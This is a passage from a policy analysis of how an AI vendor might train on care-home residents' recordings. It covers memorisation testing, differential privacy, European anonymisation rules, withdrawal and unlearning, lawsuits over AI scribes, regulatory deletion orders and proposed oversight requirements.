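A correct prediction can come from ordinary medical reasoning. The model predicted HIV for one patient whose record showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, which a doctor might also find suspicious. A more troubling case was a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. To test for memorisation, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model has probably memorised one person. In the two cases they illustrate, the predictions stayed much the same at similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

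The membership test compared 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data and found no statistically significant difference. These results are fairly reassuring about this model, but they are weaker evidence about the vendor's model, because diagnosis codes contain no names or personal phrasing and the vendor would train on what residents say. Tonekaboni and colleagues cite earlier work on a language model trained on clinical notes, in which simple methods failed to recover patients' identities but stronger ones might have succeeded.

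Language models are also more likely to memorise text that appears many times in their training data. A resident with early dementia may call for her late husband by name every evening, so three months of recordings could contain the same few sentences ninety times. Software can remove exact duplicates before training, but it would also have to recognise slightly different versions of the same sentence.

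### Rare conditions and small homes

A memorised fact is more dangerous if it applies to only one person. A condition that affects one person in 10,000 would affect about 100 patients in a hospital network with a million. In a care-home group of 1,000, probably no more than one resident would have it, so the diagnosis and the name of the group could be enough to identify her. Tonekaboni and colleagues analysed patients with rare diagnoses separately for this reason. They also analysed patients over 85 separately, because a model may be more prone to memorise their records when they make up only about 5% of the data. People of that age would be common in the care homes' own recordings, but a minority again once the vendor pooled those recordings with data from clinics.

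The vendor would also send the improved model back to the homes where it made the recordings. If the model repeated a remark about a bakery and a flood, a carer, a visiting neighbour or a resident's daughter might recognise it at once, though a stranger in another state would learn nothing from it.

### Differential privacy

Instead of trying to find every identifier, a vendor can limit how much any one person's data affects the finished model. Differential privacy gives this limit a mathematical definition. Imagine that the vendor trains the model with a resident's recordings and then again without them. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. The training method is differentially private if, for any set S of possible models,

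Pr(model in S, with her data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(model in S, without her data) + δ

and the same holds with the two cases swapped. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With an epsilon of 0 and no delta, her recordings could make no difference at all. With an epsilon of 1, they could make any outcome at most about 2.7 times more likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she was in the data could become at most 73% sure after examining the model. With an epsilon of 8, the limit is above 99.9%, so the guarantee means very little. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually learn less.

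The vendor would cap how far one resident's examples can move the weights at each step, then add random noise. The cap has to apply to each resident rather than each recording, because one resident may appear in hundreds of recordings. The guarantee weakens with every training round. Four quarterly rounds at an epsilon of 1 could add up to 4 over a year, which raises the limit from 73% to 98%. The guarantee also would not protect a carer whose name 40 residents mention, because the model could learn the name without any one resident's recordings.

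Differential privacy makes a model less accurate. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy from the start, at an epsilon of at most 2. Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee covered passages of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) rather than whole people, so someone whose words filled many passages had less protection. Fine-tuning with differential privacy should reduce accuracy less, because the starting model has already learned the language from other data. But the added noise hides whatever only a few people contribute, so the model may learn least from residents with unusual speech, whose recordings the vendor had the most reason to want.

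### When Europe treats a model as anonymous

HIPAA's test applies to the data before training, but European regulators also apply a test to the finished model. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the EU's data protection regulators concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract that person's data directly or obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

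A company that claims its model is anonymous must be able to prove it. The EDPB expects regulators to examine how the company chose and filtered its data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model against known attacks. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack. Software that blocks certain outputs may make accidental disclosure less likely, but it does not protect against someone with direct access to the weights. Regulators may also expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's own staff can use. The care-home vendor's model, with hundreds of customers, would fall in between.

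Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data can safely count as anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about that person, or infer something meaningful about them from it. If the data fail one of these criteria, the company has to analyse the risk further. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

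A company can check whether an inference depends on someone's data by comparing the result with one produced without that person's records. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison. If a model has learned that people with dementia often become restless in the evening, it may correctly guess from that general knowledge that a particular resident does. The guess counts against the model only if it would have failed without her recordings in the training set.

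The draft would create several other difficulties for the vendor. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so the vendor could not disregard a few identifiable residents. What friends, neighbours and colleagues know can count when judging whether a resident is identifiable. A contract that forbids customers to re-identify residents helps but is not enough alone. Removing identifiers is itself a use of personal data that needs a legal basis, and the vendor should not describe data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. Recordings stripped of the identifiers on HIPAA's list in Ohio could therefore still be personal data in Ireland. The EDPB's documents do not bind the UK's regulator, although the UK's law has the same origin.

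### What withdrawal can change

Codes of research ethics have recognised a right to withdraw since the Nuremberg Code of 1947, as Rothstein and colleagues recount. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, on health databases, lets people withdraw their identifiable data, but only from future use. People may also be unable to withdraw data once researchers have irreversibly de-identified it. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful, but if the model still contains personal data, the vendor needs a legal basis to go on using it.

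Suppose a resident withdraws in February, after the January round. The vendor could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What it achieves | What it costs | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete her recordings | The vendor cannot train on them again or leak them, but the finished model is unchanged | Little, if every copy carries her code | Search the vendor's storage, backups and subcontractors for the code |
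| Leave her out of the April round | Nothing new from her enters the model | Little | Compare the list of training recordings with residents' current choices |
| Apply unlearning to the January model | The model becomes less likely to reproduce what she said | Much less computing than retraining, and perhaps some quality | Compare it with a model trained without her, which the vendor probably does not have |
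| Retrain from a version that predates her recordings | The new model owes nothing to her | Another round of computing, and storage of other residents' recordings | Inspect the starting weights and the training list, then repeat part of the run |

If the vendor continues from the January model in April, her January recordings still influence the weights. If it starts again from the original base model and uses only the recordings it still has permission to use, her recordings don't influence the new weights. Starting again is a realistic option because a fine-tuned model is much easier to rebuild than one trained from scratch.

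Rebuilding the model from all the recordings so far takes more computing each quarter. If training on one quarter's recordings takes one unit of computing, rebuilding takes one, two, three and then four units over the first year, or ten in total. Adding each new quarter to the previous model takes four. Rebuilding would also require the vendor to keep a year of recordings, while some hospitals promise to delete audio within weeks. The vendor could avoid both problems by rebuilding each quarter from recent recordings alone. Everyone's older data would then drop out of the model, though the vendor would lose some useful examples.

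This would not work for a company like Abridge, which plans to use clinical data from the earliest stage of training. The base model would also contain patients' data, so removing one patient completely could mean repeating the whole process. Withdrawal is therefore much easier to honour if the vendor uses residents' recordings only in the last stage.

Unlearning is meant to avoid this expense. The vendor adjusts the weights so that the model becomes worse at reproducing certain examples, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The evidence that this removes the data is poor. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested methods that also try to keep the model useful. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge intended for removal. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the models' weights less precisely,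 a routine way to make models cheaper to run.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that further training on a small amount of loosely related data could also restore knowledge that a model had supposedly lost. Neither study used care records, and newer methods may be better. But the vendor plans to train the same model every quarter on more conversations from the same homes, which might unintentionally undo earlier unlearning. The vendor would have to repeat its tests after every round of training and every compression. Unlearning could still be a reasonable stopgap between a resident's withdrawal and the next rebuild.

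Even after a full rebuild, the old model still exists. If customers run their own copies, the vendor has to replace every one. That is simpler if the model runs only on the vendor's servers, as Abridge intends. The vendor should also check whether it has used the old model's output to train anything else.

Before the 600 residents decide, the vendor could therefore honestly promise to delete a resident's recordings within days of her withdrawal, rebuild the model without them at the next quarterly round, and retire the old version by a fixed date. She would remain in the model until the old version is retired. If the vendor cannot promise this, it should tell residents that withdrawal affects only future training.

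### People who object to the use itself

Even if the vendor solved all these problems and nobody could ever connect the model with a resident, some residents would still object. One might not want a company to profit from her last conversations with her husband. Another might dislike the idea of AI in care homes and not want to help improve it.

Some evidence fits this kind of objection. The Australian couples in the genetic screening project were more than twice as likely to let universities use their data as to let companies use it. The data was the same in both cases, so the risk in the data cannot explain the gap, although some couples may have trusted universities to guard it better. In *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models*, Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) are concerned that developers now reuse brain recordings for open-ended purposes when clinics and researchers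 made them for limited ones. They suggest thinking about such data more in terms of stewardship and dignity and less in terms of ownership. The same approach could apply to a private conversation during a bath.

The vendor could reply that a resident loses nothing if nobody can identify her and her recordings barely change the model. It could add that people contribute to statistics all the time without being asked, and that other residents' notes might improve. This argument is persuasive for a count of falls across the homes. It is weaker for recordings of private conversations that a company wants for its own product, because the residents never agreed to supply the company.

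The reply also undermines the vendor's case for including her, because if her recordings barely change the model, the vendor loses almost nothing by leaving them out. Differential privacy guarantees that the model would be nearly the same without her. The vendor can fairly say that it would matter if hundreds of residents refused, but that is a reason to persuade them, which de-identifying their recordings doesn't do. A resident who objects to the use needs the chance to refuse before the vendor removes her name, while it can still tell which recordings are hers.

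## What has happened when care data was used without clear permission?

A resident who never had the chance to refuse would have to rely on a court or regulator afterwards. Patients, journalists and regulators in the United States, Britain and Australia have challenged hospitals and companies for using care data without clear permission. Most of these challenges did not lead to changes in any trained model.

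### Three lawsuits over Abridge's scribe

Jose Saucedo learned from his medical notes that an AI scribe had recorded his July 2025 appointment at a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego. According to the notes, he knew about the recording and had consented, but he denies both. In November 2025 he sued Sharp in a California state court, alleging that Abridge's tool inserted such statements into charts automatically (de Marco, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, 2025). He also alleges that the clinic apologised and told him the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

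Saucedo's case is a proposed class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position and a judge later decides whether they can proceed as a group. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* calls the case one of the first of its kind against a health system. Sharp has declined to comment, and the case was still open in April 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

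On 8 April 2026 three patients sued two more Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court. In the complaint their lawyers filed, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), they allege that nobody clearly told them an AI tool would record their visits and send the audio outside the clinic. They make a weaker allegation about training, that people outside the clinic "may" have had access to the recordings for purposes such as troubleshooting, quality assurance and "model improvement". They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove. No court had reported a ruling on these claims by early December 2026.

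The case against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio is closer to the care-home vendor's plan. A mother using the name Jane Doe has filed a federal complaint alleging that the hospital used Abridge's AI tool to record her children's visits without meaningful consent, according to WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026). Her children's care included mental health services. She also alleges that the recordings were sent to Abridge's servers and that the company used them to improve its products, as Van Alstin reported in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026). She claims that when the hospital did ask parents for consent, it sometimes didn't mention AI training. She wants the court to stop the hospital from using the tool and to award damages.

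The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says the technology it uses is secure and complies with HIPAA. Both sides could be partly right, since a hospital could comply with HIPAA while its vendor trained on de-identified copies of children's conversations. The mother would have to prove that this happened in Dayton.

Van Alstin reported that the Dayton case already had class-action status, while WHIO reported only that the mother had filed a class action. WHIO's version is much more likely to be correct, because both reports appeared in the last days of November and a judge normally certifies a class after months of argument.

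In all three cases the patients sued the care provider, not Abridge, so the provider would pay any damages and have to follow any court order. Abridge's terms make clinicians responsible for consent, and its website offers them a script for requesting it, EMARKETER noted. Saucedo wants corrected medical records and a ban on using the tool without proper consent. The Sutter plaintiffs want the court to require safeguards that prevent recording without consent, according to HIPAA Journal. These orders would protect future patients, but they would not change a model that Abridge had already trained.

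### Why patients sue over the recording

HIPAA lets patients complain to the government but not sue, so the Sutter plaintiffs rely on other laws, several of which set fixed damages. California's Invasion of Privacy Act bars recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents, and allows $5,000 per violation or three times the person's losses, whichever is greater. California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act generally requires a patient's authorisation before a provider discloses medical information, and allows $1,000 for a negligent release even if the patient has lost nothing. The federal Wiretap Act allows up to $10,000.

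If a court accepted Saucedo's estimate and awarded $5,000 for one recording of each patient, Sharp would owe $500 million. Class actions usually settle for far less, but the figure helps explain why lawyers take these cases. No comparable federal law entitles patients to payment when a company trains a model on a conversation that a doctor lawfully recorded.

Patients are therefore using recording law as a poor substitute for a law on data use. If Sharp had asked every patient for permission to record, Saucedo's main claim would fail even if the vendor later trained AI on the recordings. Recording law also protects only live speech, so it would not help a resident if a vendor trained on her fall-sensor readings or on carers' corrections to her notes.

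The confidentiality claim is closer to the real complaint. Hospitals can reply that California's act lets them share records with companies that process medical data for them. That exception fits a scribe that drafts notes, but a vendor that keeps a copy for its own product would have trouble relying on it. A court may have to decide whether training is part of the service. In a piece on the Sutter case, the law firm Alston & Bird warns health systems that laws written before AI still apply when an outside vendor transcribes their conversations.

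Patients' chances of winning in court also depend on where they live. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a recent class action in Pittsburgh that accuses health care providers of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretapping law by using AI. Pennsylvania, like California, generally requires everyone in a conversation to consent to a recording. Ohio and the federal Wiretap Act generally require only one participant's consent, which a doctor gives by switching on an AI scribe. The Dayton mother may therefore need a different argument. She could perhaps rely on a 1999 Ohio Supreme Court decision that lets patients sue a hospital for disclosing confidential medical information without authority.

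In a care home, the one-participant rule would cover a carer talking with a resident, but not a resident and her daughter talking privately after the carer has left the room, if the microphone is still on.

Some judges also consider what the vendor can do with a recording. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes *Valencia v. Invoca*, a Californian case about software that analyses customers' telephone calls. Invoca argued that it was merely an extension of the business the customers had called. In November 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim, holding that Invoca's ability to use the conversations for its own purposes was enough to make it an eavesdropper, if the customers could prove their case. Other Californian judges require proof that the company actually used the conversations. The care-home vendor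 would probably count as an outsider under either test once it trained a product on the recordings, and a notice about note-taking might not cover that training.

A federal court in Illinois reached a different result in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, which Farley and Saladrigas also discuss. RingCentral, a telephone service, used AI to transcribe and summarise calls to dental clinics. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026 because the federal Wiretap Act exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the AI analysis was essential to the service RingCentral sold. The vendor of a scribe used in a consulting room could not easily use that exemption, because the scribe carries no calls. Federal courts hear claims only from people with a concrete injury. The court in *Lisota* accepted that secret listening qualifies, because it resembles the old legal wrong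 of intruding on someone's privacy, but an appeals court covering Illinois had already rejected a patient's claim about model training.

### When the records are de-identified

Matt Dinerstein, who had stayed as a patient at the University of Chicago Medical Center, sued the hospital, its university and Google in 2019. The hospital had given Google the records of its adult patients from 2010 to 2016 to develop models that predict medical events. It had removed names and most other identifying details but left in the dates of treatment. Dinerstein argued that Google could match those dates with what it knew about people's movements, and he claimed breach of contract and of privacy under Illinois law.

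A judge dismissed the case in 2020, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 for a different reason. Dinerstein had not alleged that Google had identified him or tried to, and Google's agreement with the hospital forbade it. Without an injury, he had no case that a federal court could hear, so the judges did not have to decide whether patients should have had a say in the training. The same health system, UChicago Medicine, now promises patients that its scribe involves no secondary use of their data.

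A more recent suit over Google's Gemini assistant, unrelated to health care, met a similar obstacle. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, a California judge dismissed it in July 2026 because the users had not specified what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced, but allowed them to try again. People outside a company can rarely supply those details about its training data.

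An Australian regulator reached much the same position as the American appeals court. The country's largest radiology chain, I-MED, formed a joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai in 2019 and supplied around 30 million scans, with their diagnostic reports, to train a tool for reading scans. The news site Crikey revealed the arrangement in September 2024 and found no evidence that patients had agreed to it. Neither company disputed this, according to *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, an article by the Australian consumer group CHOICE.

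In July 2025 Australia's privacy regulator concluded that I-MED had not broken the Privacy Act, because it had de-identified the data and they no longer counted as personal information. The regulator's office told CHOICE that this depended on the strict controls around the data, and that the same scans might not count as de-identified if someone released them publicly. In a separate survey for Australia's competition regulator, 83% of people thought companies should need their approval before training AI on their data, though under the privacy regulator's finding the Act did not require I-MED to get it. The care-home vendor could not assume the same result, since a resident's voice and stories are harder to de-identify than a chest X-ray.

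The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, did find a breach when the records still identified people. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns clinicians about acute kidney injury. The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app was for their direct care. In July 2017 the ICO found that the trust had not told patients enough, that patients would not have expected this use, and that the number of records was excessive for a test. It did not fine the trust, which signed an undertaking to correct its practices. The ICO acted against the trust, which was responsible for the data, and not against DeepMind. Streams used a standard NHS formula, so there was no trained model to delete.

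A former patient, Andrew Prismall, then tried to sue Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone in the dataset. The High Court stopped the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. To represent the whole group, Prismall could use only facts true of every member, and those facts were not enough to give every member a viable claim. One person's record might reveal an abortion, while another's might show only a brief visit with nothing sensitive. The care-home residents could have the same difficulty in England, because what the microphone recorded would differ so much from one resident to another.

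### How people find out

Gail Renee Raphael, a patient in Washington State, knew about her doctor's AI scribe and wanted the recording it made. The scribe had been running during a telehealth visit in March 2026, her last with her primary care doctor, Law360 reported in *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. In *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Clark County judge decided that patients have no right to such recordings. The judge treated the audio as administrative material, much like handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association, which had filed a brief in the case.

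The comparison is reasonable if a doctor keeps the audio only until the note is finished. It is less convincing when a vendor copies the conversation to build a product, because the recording is then used for something unrelated to the doctor's paperwork. A county court's decision does not bind other courts, but if they follow it, a patient could not use the audio to check her notes or find out what the vendor had received.

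Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced on 5 November 2026 that unnamed individuals had put patients' information into AI tools for radiology research, without the patients' permission and against its privacy policies (Stempniak, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, 2026). The information included record numbers, dates and diagnoses, but not names or addresses. Weill Cornell found no evidence that unauthorised people had accessed it. It suspended the research and asked for all the data to be deleted.

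Weill Cornell had discovered the problem on 6 September, exactly 60 days before the announcement, which is the longest HIPAA allows for telling patients about a breach. HIPAA's notice rule applies only to protected health information. If the researchers had first de-identified the records to HIPAA's standard, they could have put the same diagnoses into the same tools, and the law would not have required anyone to tell the patients.

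Ethics review does not always prevent patient data from being shared by mistake. In May 2026, someone working on a study that an ethics board had approved at Loma Linda University Health, in California, accidentally uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform. The institution asked the platform to delete it (Loma Linda University Health, 2026).

Users of Crisis Text Line learned from a Politico report in January 2022 that the helpline had shared conversation data, with identifying details removed, with Loris, a company it had founded and partly owned. Loris sold software to help customer-service staff handle difficult conversations. The helpline had relied on people accepting its terms of service, which it linked to when they first texted. Within days, in response to public criticism, the helpline stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete the data Loris held, but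 not the software it had already built. No court had yet decided whether someone texting in a crisis had really agreed.

### Orders to delete a model

The clearest example of a regulator acting against models as well as data involves Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers). The app collected names, birth dates, weights and food diaries from children as young as eight. In March 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the companies had done this without properly notifying parents or getting their consent, which a federal law on children's online privacy requires. In a settlement, the companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data they had collected unlawfully, and destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with it.

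The FTC had required something similar of Everalbum, a photo storage app, in 2021. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its face recognition feature and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had built with users' photos. Both companies settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced the deletions. European regulators may have a similar power. In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB listed erasing the model among the measures regulators could consider if it was trained unlawfully.

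The effect of an order like the one against WW would depend on how the care-home vendor trains its model. Suppose the FTC decided in December that the vendor had used January's recordings unlawfully. If the vendor had kept training the same model every quarter, all four of that year's versions would have been developed partly with those recordings, and it would have to destroy them all. If it had started each round from the base model and used only that quarter's recordings, it would have to destroy only the January version. The vendor would need reliable lists of the recordings used to train each version to show which case applied.

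But the FTC needs a legal violation first. In Kurbo's case, the companies had collected children's data illegally. For adults, the agency would usually have to show that a company had acted deceptively or unfairly. It could easily accuse a vendor of deception if the vendor promised care homes it would never train on their recordings and then did. A vendor whose contract openly allowed training on de-identified data would be much harder to accuse, even if no resident had seen the contract.

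| Case | Who acted, and against whom | The wrong alleged or found | What happened to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, Sutter and MemorialCare, Dayton | Patients or a parent, against care providers | Alleged recording without consent; at Dayton, also alleged use to improve a product | No known order |
| *Raphael v. Mantei* | A patient seeking her recording | The judge found no right to it | The case did not concern one |
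| Weill Cornell | The institution investigated itself | It found a breach of its own policies | It announced no action on any model |
| Dinerstein | A patient, against a hospital, its university and Google | The appeals court found no injury it could consider | Unchanged |
| I-MED | The Australian regulator, looking into I-MED | It found no breach | Still in use |
| Royal Free | The British regulator, against the hospital trust | It found excessive sharing without proper notice | The app had no trained model |
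| Crisis Text Line | Journalists and the public, against the helpline | No legal finding | The helpline asked only for deletion of data |
| WW and Kurbo | The FTC, against the companies | Alleged collection without parents' consent | The settlement required deletion |

Only the regulator in the last case required a model to be deleted, using a law about children. Foresight, the NHS model, still existed after officials paused it in 2025.

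### If the care-home vendor trained first

Suppose the homes told all 1,000 residents only about note-taking, and the vendor then trained on their recordings for a year. An American resident who had agreed to the notes would have a weak claim over the recording. If the vendor had also de-identified the transcripts, a federal court might find, as one did with Dinerstein, that she had suffered no injury. A complaint to HHS would probably fail too, because HIPAA would no longer apply to them.

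In England she could complain to the ICO, which could investigate both the homes and the vendor, since the vendor would be deciding for itself how to use the recordings. She could also sue for herself, but a single claim on behalf of all 1,000 residents could fail, as Prismall's did. For most of the 400 residents without capacity, a relative or another representative would have to discover the problem and start the claim.

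Relatives would have little way of knowing whether a resident's recordings had been used to train a model. The vendor would not note the training in her chart, and neither she nor her daughter could tell from the finished notes whose recordings had been used.

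## What oversight would an equivalent standard need?

A resident's daughter cannot object to a training round she never hears about, so someone with access to the vendor's records has to check it for her, preferably before it starts. Consent cannot replace that check, however well the homes ask for it. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, reviewed broad, dynamic and tiered consent and concluded that consent alone is not enough to govern health data. European law has the most developed system of outside checks, but it is designed for companies that have to ask for data, and the care-home vendor already has the recordings.

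### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, which the European Union adopted in February 2025, requires every member state to set up a health data access body, a public authority that decides who may reuse health data for purposes other than care. A company applies to it with a description of the data, the intended use, the expected benefit and the safeguards. The body can approve only purposes on a fixed list, which includes improving the delivery of care and scientific research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care. Such research can include "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". Companies may not use the data to advertise, raise someone's insurance premium, or make other decisions that harm the people concerned.

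The body has three months to decide on an application and can take three more. A permit can last up to 10 years and be extended once by up to 10 more, so one permit could cover 40 quarterly training rounds, or 80 with the extension. The company works on the data in a secure processing environment that only the people named in the permit can enter. It receives anonymised data unless it shows that it needs coded data, and it may take out only material that no longer identifies anyone. The body publishes applications, permits and refusals, with its reasons for refusing.

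People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. But an opt-out does not affect existing permits. If a resident opted out in the second year of a ten-year permit, the company could keep using the records it covered for eight more years. Countries may also override opt-outs for public bodies and others with public health tasks if they cannot get the data another way, but a company improving its own product would not qualify.

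Each country designs its own opt-out. Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, point out that a person's choice does not automatically apply in another country. A Belgian who spends the winter in a Spanish care home might have to opt out in both countries. The guideline comes from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project in which national health organisations are preparing for the new system.

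Member states must name their access bodies by 26 March 2027, and most of the rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. The rules on genetic data and clinical trials follow in 2031. The European Commission (2026) has adopted rules for the board that will coordinate the system, but national preparations are uneven. The European Patients' Forum (2026), a coalition of patient organisations, reports that the Czech Republic has postponed its more complex secondary-use rules until the EU gives more guidance. Its Spanish and German members worry that neither country has a clear test of public interest.

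The vendor's quarterly training rounds would not fit easily into the list of permitted purposes. TEHDAS2's *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026), which is not binding, treats AI training as permissible only when it serves scientific research. It describes a project that mainly trains an existing system and produces little new knowledge as a borderline case. However, a company that has already released a prognostic tool could apply to update it with recent data as an improvement to care. The vendor might argue that its rounds are similar, although the guideline excludes projects whose aim is AI innovation. The vendor would need a permit whichever purpose it chose, whereas under American rules, classifying the work differently can remove the review.

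The regulation has a large gap, though, because it does not affect contracts in which organisations agree access to data for secondary use. If the care-home group's contract allows training, the vendor can train on the recordings on its own servers without a permit, although it would need one to get the records of a rival's customers. Only the GDPR and national law would then limit what it does with the recordings.

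The vendor might have to supply data to others. The regulation defines a "health data holder" to include companies that develop products for the care sector and control health data, and holders must provide the listed kinds of data when an access body asks. It is unclear whether care-home audio is on that list. If it is, a university could need a permit, a secure environment and a published application to study the recordings, even though the vendor was training on them without meeting any of these requirements.

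### Committees, trusts, contracts and accreditors

A data access committee decides whether an applicant may use data that someone else holds. Such committees can catch problems, as when the NHS's advisers refused to support an application that contained inconsistent descriptions of the project. But they cannot review projects that never reach them. The Foresight model went ahead under an agreement that let a consortium approve its own projects. Committees also interpret promises in ways that surprise the public. In November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had shared data with companies serving the insurance industry, although it had earlier said that insurers would not have access. UK Biobank defended the projects as health research. It publishes summaries of the projects it approves, so outsiders could check what it had allowed.

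In a data trust, trustees hold rights over data and owe a legal duty to the people the data describe. This suits care homes because trustees would owe their loyalty to residents, while a vendor owes its loyalty to shareholders. There is little evidence of how trusts perform. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three pilots in 2019, none of them on health records. The Data Trusts Initiative, led from Cambridge, later funded a pilot on GP records. These projects tested designs and consulted people, but don't seem to have produced a trust with a long record of deciding on companies' requests. Trustees would also need an income, and if it came from vendors' fees, they would have the same conflict of interest as a commercial ethics board.

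A care provider can refuse training in its contract with the vendor. Kaiser chose a scribe that did not need patient data for training, and US government buyers get stricter terms from Abridge than other customers do. Providers also refuse reputable applicants. Rothstein and colleagues note that only a minority of GPs have approved releasing patients' records to UK Biobank, probably because of worries about privacy and security. But a provider with 1,000 residents has much less bargaining power than Kaiser, and its residents cannot enforce the contract. A contract can also protect the company more than the patients. When Dinerstein sued over hospital records, Google's promise not to re-identify anyone helped defeat his claim.

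Accreditors could push many providers towards better contracts at once. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends telling patients about AI and signing data agreements that define permitted uses, ban re-identification and let the hospital audit the vendor. The guidance is voluntary, and so is the certification the two organisations planned to base on it. Neither organisation seems to have published evidence that hospitals which follow the guidance restrict training more than others. The terms would have more force if the Joint Commission made them a condition of accreditation, because hospitals rely on accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. That requirement would still not cover many care homes.

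### Ten requirements

Some of the requirements below already exist in law, and named sources have proposed others. The rest, marked in the table, are inferences from how the existing rules fail.

American oversight depends on whether a project counts as research and whether the data identify anyone, so a vendor can avoid it. It would be better to require review whenever a vendor uses data from someone's care to change the weights of a model that anyone outside that care provider would use. This rule would cover de-identified recordings and carers' corrections, whoever paid for the work. It would not cover note drafting, templates or a separate copy of the model tuned for one group of homes. Norway already has a similarly broad trigger. According to *Secondary health data use needs clear governance*, its routes for secondary use of health data cover research, AI development and quality improvement,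 and projects that combine several purposes follow the same steps.

An independent panel would review each training purpose before training began, because a vendor shouldn't approve its own requests. The panel needs people who receive care and someone who understands how models are trained. RUDY already has patients on its access committee, whereas the European regulation only requires access bodies to cooperate with patients' representatives. The panel would do a full review once a year and whenever the purpose changed. Before each training round, two members would check the vendor's plan against the permit.

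Permission for training would be separate from agreement to the notes, because accepting a scribe doesn't mean agreeing to training. An outside adviser would ask for it in the yearly conversation, and silence would count as refusal. Residents who lack capacity would take part only in a separate study, under the Mental Capacity Act's existing rules for research.

Each permission would name one use and last 12 months, so a vendor could not collect recordings for care notes and later use the model for something else. That limit should still apply if the company is sold. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, its customers' genetic data were among the assets for sale, and several American states objected that customers should have to agree first. A buyer of the care-home vendor should have to apply to the panel again before it trains on any data or uses the model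 for a new purpose.

Someone other than the vendor should test each model for leakage before release, since the vendor has a commercial reason not to find any. The European plans include a similar checkpoint. TEHDAS2's *D7.4 Technical, functional and security specifications of Secure Processing Environments* (2026) covers federated learning, in which several secure environments train one model together without exchanging individual records. The company receives the finished model only after a privacy risk assessment and approval by the access body. The care-home recordings could also stay in a secure environment, so the vendor would never hold a copy. The panel should decide in advance what result would count as a failure, to avoid a dispute after the vendor has spent its money.

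A withdrawal made before the published cut-off would take effect at the next training round, rather than at the next permit, as in the European system. The vendor would then rebuild the model and retire the old version.

A public register would help relatives find out about training. Each entry would list the homes, the number of residents whose recordings the vendor used, the purpose, the test results and the customers using the model. A resident or her representative could also ask privately which training rounds included her. The register should include rejected applications, as the European one will, so that a vendor cannot quietly take one to another panel.

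An auditor would then check that the vendor had done what it promised. If one in every 100 recordings on the training list should not be there, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such recording. Checking the sample would take 25 hours at five minutes per recording. The auditor would also need a stored copy of the training software and the starting weights to repeat part of the training run. The secure environment's logs might not be enough, since TEHDAS2 proposes recording logins and data transfers but not everything a user does.

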